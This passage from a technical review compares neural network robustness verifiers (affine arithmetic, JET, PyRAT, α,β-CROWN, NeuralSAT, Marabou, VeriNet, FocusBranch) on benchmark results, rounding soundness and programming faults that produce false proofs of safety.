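Szász and Bánhelyi tried affine forms in their 2024 article and accounted for rounding errors with either interval coefficients or extra noise symbols. They compared affine arithmetic with three other methods on six ReLU networks published with the ERAN verifier. The table gives the average width of the output intervals when each input interval is 0.1 wide.

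| Network | Plain intervals | Separate lower and upper functions | Affine forms | Symbolic propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 | 24.31 | 12.83 | 14.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 53.41 | 26.91 | 28.48 | 2.41 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 5,385.14 | 2,260.30 | 843.41 | 4.85 |
| 6 layers of 500, normal training | 315.58 | 101.89 | 131.77 | 0.41 |
| 6 layers of 500, adversarial training at 0.1 | 444.36 | 82.27 | 15.67 | 0.10 |
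| 6 layers of 500, adversarial training at 0.3 | 170.57 | 36.38 | 13.39 | 0.11 |

The widths in the last two columns differ by a factor of 174 on the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, which is puzzling because they should agree in exact arithmetic. For each unstable neuron, symbolic propagation adds a variable between 0 and some number M, while affine arithmetic adds M/2 plus a noise symbol with coefficient M/2. Only the notation differs, as with VeriNet and DeepZ. Ordinary rounding errors are far too small to explain the gap.

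One possible cause is the article's formula for the new noise symbol, which gives its coefficient as the interval from 0 to M/2 instead of the number M/2. A program that followed this formula literally would lose the cancellation that affine arithmetic is meant to provide, because subtracting such a term from itself would give a coefficient between -M/2 and M/2 instead of 0. Szász and Bánhelyi don't explain the gap, so their figures are weak evidence against affine forms themselves.

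Szász and Bánhelyi computed only one enclosure per region, without branch and bound, and did not report how many images they could prove robust. The widths of the output intervals only indicate how large a lead the right label would need for a proof. If every output interval has width w, the right label's score can fall by at most w and a wrong label's can rise by at most w, so a lead of more than 2w at the original image is enough. For the normally trained network with six layers, symbolic propagation would need a lead of 0.82 and the affine program about 264.

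### How far splitting can go

Symbolic propagation on a graphics processor took at most 0.0047 seconds per region for these networks. At that speed, a program that processes one box at a time can bound about 18 million (roughly 2^24) boxes a day.

Halving the ranges of 24 pixels once each in a 784-pixel image produces 2^24 boxes and leaves the other 760 ranges whole. With five inputs, the same number of boxes would divide every range into about 28 parts. Branch and bound usually does better because it discards many boxes early, and a graphics processor can work on several boxes at once. But a program 1,000 times as fast would gain only about ten more halvings in each branch.

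The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have only five inputs, so they are a natural target. Input splitting decided almost all of their properties in tests by Bunel and colleagues, although it relied on a floating-point solver for its bounds.

ReluVal comes closest to rigorous branch and bound on these networks, but it is unclear whether it handles rounding inside its matrix multiplications rigorously. Marabou, whose proofs are checked separately, is another option.

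### JET and PyRAT on nine small problems

The constraint solver JET is a recent attempt at rigorous branch and bound. After narrowing a box, it runs the network at the midpoint. If that gives no counterexample, JET halves the widest input range. It splits only the inputs, because they determine every other value in the network.

Tsao and Talbot presented a first test in July 2026. They used SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025 for checking whether verifiers give correct answers. It contains 100 problems, half of which have a counterexample, and every network has one hidden layer. They chose three small, three medium and three large problems and gave each tool five minutes per problem. Their machine had two 14-core processors and an Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

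They also switched off attacks, the quick searches for counterexamples that many verifiers run first, to compare the solving methods themselves. Besides JET and PyRAT, the test included α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which uses a MILP solver for its linear constraints. The table counts each tool's answers.

| Tool | Counterexample found | Correctly "safe" | Wrongly "safe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
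| JET, CPU or graphics processor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, CPU with sound rounding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or graphics processor | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

JET decided only two problems, both by finding a counterexample, and proved none safe. It gave no wrong answers, which Tsao and Talbot present as a demonstration of its soundness. But a verifier that never answers "safe" cannot give a false proof of safety, so these results provide little evidence that JET's proofs can be trusted. The argument for its soundness depends on its outward rounding.

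Tsao and Talbot also call JET's performance competitive with tools that use more complex bounds. JET gave more correct answers than PyRAT or α,β-CROWN in these settings. But NeuralSAT decided eight problems and Marabou six, and JET decided no problems outside the small group. It also ran out of time on the one safe problem in that group, which PyRAT proved safe with sound rounding.

The rules of the comparison may have helped JET slightly. JET runs the network at the midpoint of every box, which is a simple search for counterexamples, and it kept this step while other tools ran with their attacks switched off. Switching off attacks didn't affect Marabou's result, because Marabou has none.

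Tsao and Talbot, who developed JET, see two likely obstacles to verifying larger networks. The first is that JET breaks every constraint into pieces with at most three variables. A neuron with 100 inputs then needs about 200 pieces, one for each multiplication and addition, and a layer of 100 such neurons needs about 20,000. The second is that plain intervals give loose bounds. Tsao and Talbot plan to try other ways of breaking up the weighted sums and to add bounds that record how neurons depend on each other, as affine forms do.

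PyRAT's poor result with sound rounding has been attributed to the time the CPU spends switching between rounding modes. Some of this delay may be avoidable, since a program can be written to switch modes less often. PyRAT's GPU version was faster and answered three problems, two of them incorrectly.

Together, the two tools with rounding control decided three of the nine problems, and only one of those answers was a proof. Because the sample is small, the benchmark is unusual and the time limit was short, this doesn't show that rigorous tools would do as badly on ordinary networks of the same size. But so far there is little published evidence that they would do better.

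### What faster verifiers achieve

At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved all 100 SAT-ReLU problems without a wrong answer. Both combined attacks with a MILP solver for that benchmark. Tsao and Talbot got wrong answers from α,β-CROWN when they switched off its attacks and used its default branch and bound. Users therefore can't assume that a tool will be as reliable with other settings as it was in the configuration its developers entered.

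Verifiers without rounding control have long handled much larger networks. In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet, which uses symbolic intervals and splits neurons, on a 56,384-ReLU classifier for small colour photographs. They believed this was the largest network that any complete method had verified. The table shows the results for 50 images, with a one-hour limit per image.

| Radius | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
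|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The success rate drops sharply between a radius of 0.2 and 0.5. These radii apparently use the scale from 0 to 255, on which neighbouring brightness levels are 1 apart. If so, every region in which VeriNet proved robustness contained only one 8-bit image, the original.

On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images safe at a radius of 5 but only one at a radius of 10. Difficulty therefore depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of neurons. Verification can be easy for a large network over a tiny region, yet may be impractical for a much smaller network over a region of practical interest.

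Henriksen and Lomuscio state that VeriNet isn't sound for floating-point arithmetic, but that they knew of no case in the literature where this had mattered for robustness. Jia and Rinard published their counterexamples to MIPVerify's proofs in the same year.

VeriNet also verified significantly more cases than DeepPoly, which does control rounding, on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, most of that advantage probably came from tighter linear bounds on the activation functions. DeepPoly also doesn't split, so the comparison doesn't measure how much rounding control hinders verification.

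Verifiers with rounding control can handle large networks if they don't need to split, as DeepZ's results on a classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons showed. That classifier was trained to be easy to verify, and for such networks a single rigorous enclosure may be enough. Large networks with ordinary training are difficult because the first enclosure is too loose and splitting is too slow.

### Changing only a few pixels

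Input splitting can work on images when the property restricts which inputs may change. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change at most k pixels but may give them any brightness. The region of allowed inputs isn't a box. A 784-pixel image with k = 5 has about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets of changed pixels.

FocusBranch computes a linear lower bound on the right label's lead over each wrong label. For each pixel, it calculates how much a change could reduce this bound, then subtracts the k largest reductions. This covers every possible set of k pixels in one calculation. If the result is positive for every wrong label, the image is robust.

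If the bound is too loose, FocusBranch splits the problem by where the changes occur. Each subproblem has a set of focus pixels and a limit on how many changes may fall outside that set. The program can add a pixel to the set and lower the limit by one, or replace a large set with several smaller ones that together cover all cases. It chooses between these options by sampling subproblems and estimating the total running time.

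If a subproblem eventually allows changes only in k particular pixels and the bound still fails, FocusBranch passes it to Gurobi as a MILP.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 classifiers with 384 to 34,688 neurons, using four Nvidia H100 graphics processors. They allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They left out images that the network misclassified or for which they already knew a counterexample. Adding up their results for each value of k gives the following totals.

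| Pixels that may change | Images tested | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

The first row includes two networks that Deng and colleagues tested only by changing three pixels, because the bounds for these networks were so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on the MILP solver. FocusBranch verified eight of nine images on one of them, the largest network. The other classifies colour photographs, where changing three pixels alters nine inputs.

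On the fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 1,599 of 1,817 cases, while a direct MILP encoding of the same problems, solved with Gurobi, verified 1,245. FocusBranch took 44.6 seconds on average and the MILP encoding took 58.7, but each average covers only the cases that method verified. On the convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 1,200 cases and the MILP encoding verified none.

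This is good evidence that splitting can be faster than a direct MILP encoding when the split matches the property. It doesn't show whether either method is rigorous, since both depend on Gurobi. FocusBranch's soundness theorem assumes a sound MILP solver, and FocusBranch's own linear bounds would also need outward rounding.

A rigorous version seems feasible for grey images. Once FocusBranch has fixed k pixels, the remaining region is a box with only k inputs, about as many as an ACAS Xu network has. A verifier could split this box further using outward-rounded bounds instead of calling Gurobi. Deng and colleagues mention an earlier verifier for compressed-sensing decoders that also ends by splitting the input box, though not for rigour. It is unknown how much slower this would be on a classifier with thousands of neurons.

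### Rounding errors and programming errors

Faulty assumptions in a verifier's code, as well as rounding, can make its answers wrong. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a library for computing linear bounds, out of their comparison because it reported some images as verified when they had known counterexamples. They traced the fault to its code for handling changes to a few pixels, which assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1. Many networks take standardised inputs, calculated by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which can be negative or well above 1.

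If a pixel can range from -0.4 to 2.8 but the program assumes 0 to 1, the program leaves out most of the region. It would produce the same false proof with exact arithmetic. The underlying method is sound, as Deng and colleagues point out, so the remedy is to correct the code.

When Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, they found a different fault, a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results for convolutional networks. They corrected it as best they could before running their tests. Outward rounding would not have prevented such errors either.

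The cause of the wrong answers in the SAT-ReLU test is less clear. Tsao and Talbot attribute them to floating-point rounding, which is plausible because PyRAT's GPU version doesn't control rounding, and α,β-CROWN returned "safe" on a CPU and "unknown" on a GPU for the same problem. But PyRAT with sound rounding timed out on both problems that the GPU version got wrong, so the test doesn't show that better rounding would have led to the right answer. The two versions of PyRAT may also differ in other ways.

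A more informative test would change only the arithmetic. PyRAT's users can switch off sound rounding on the CPU, so researchers could run the same program on the same problem with and without it, letting both runs finish. They could also repeat a run in higher precision. If the false proof disappears, rounding is the likely cause. If it remains, the fault is more likely in the code or in the way the program represents the problem.

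Tsao and Talbot also tested Gurobi for rounding errors by having it solve six equations with sines and cosines. They compared its solution with boxes from IBEX, an interval solver whose boxes are guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the closest box, by at most about 3 × 10^-14. This confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but the deviation is far smaller than Gurobi's constraint tolerance of 10^-6, and the equations don't describe a ReLU network. The false proofs on the Szeged group's networks are much stronger evidence against relying on a MILP solver.

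Problems with known answers can expose both kinds of fault. The benchmarks SAT-ReLU and SoundnessBench provide such problems for checking verifiers. Tsao and Talbot note that earlier work with SoundnessBench had raised doubts about Marabou's correctness, although Marabou made no mistakes in their own nine tests. A wrong answer on such a benchmark proves that a tool is unsound in that configuration, but finding the cause takes a separate investigation. Correct answers on a few problems can't rule out either kind of fault elsewhere.
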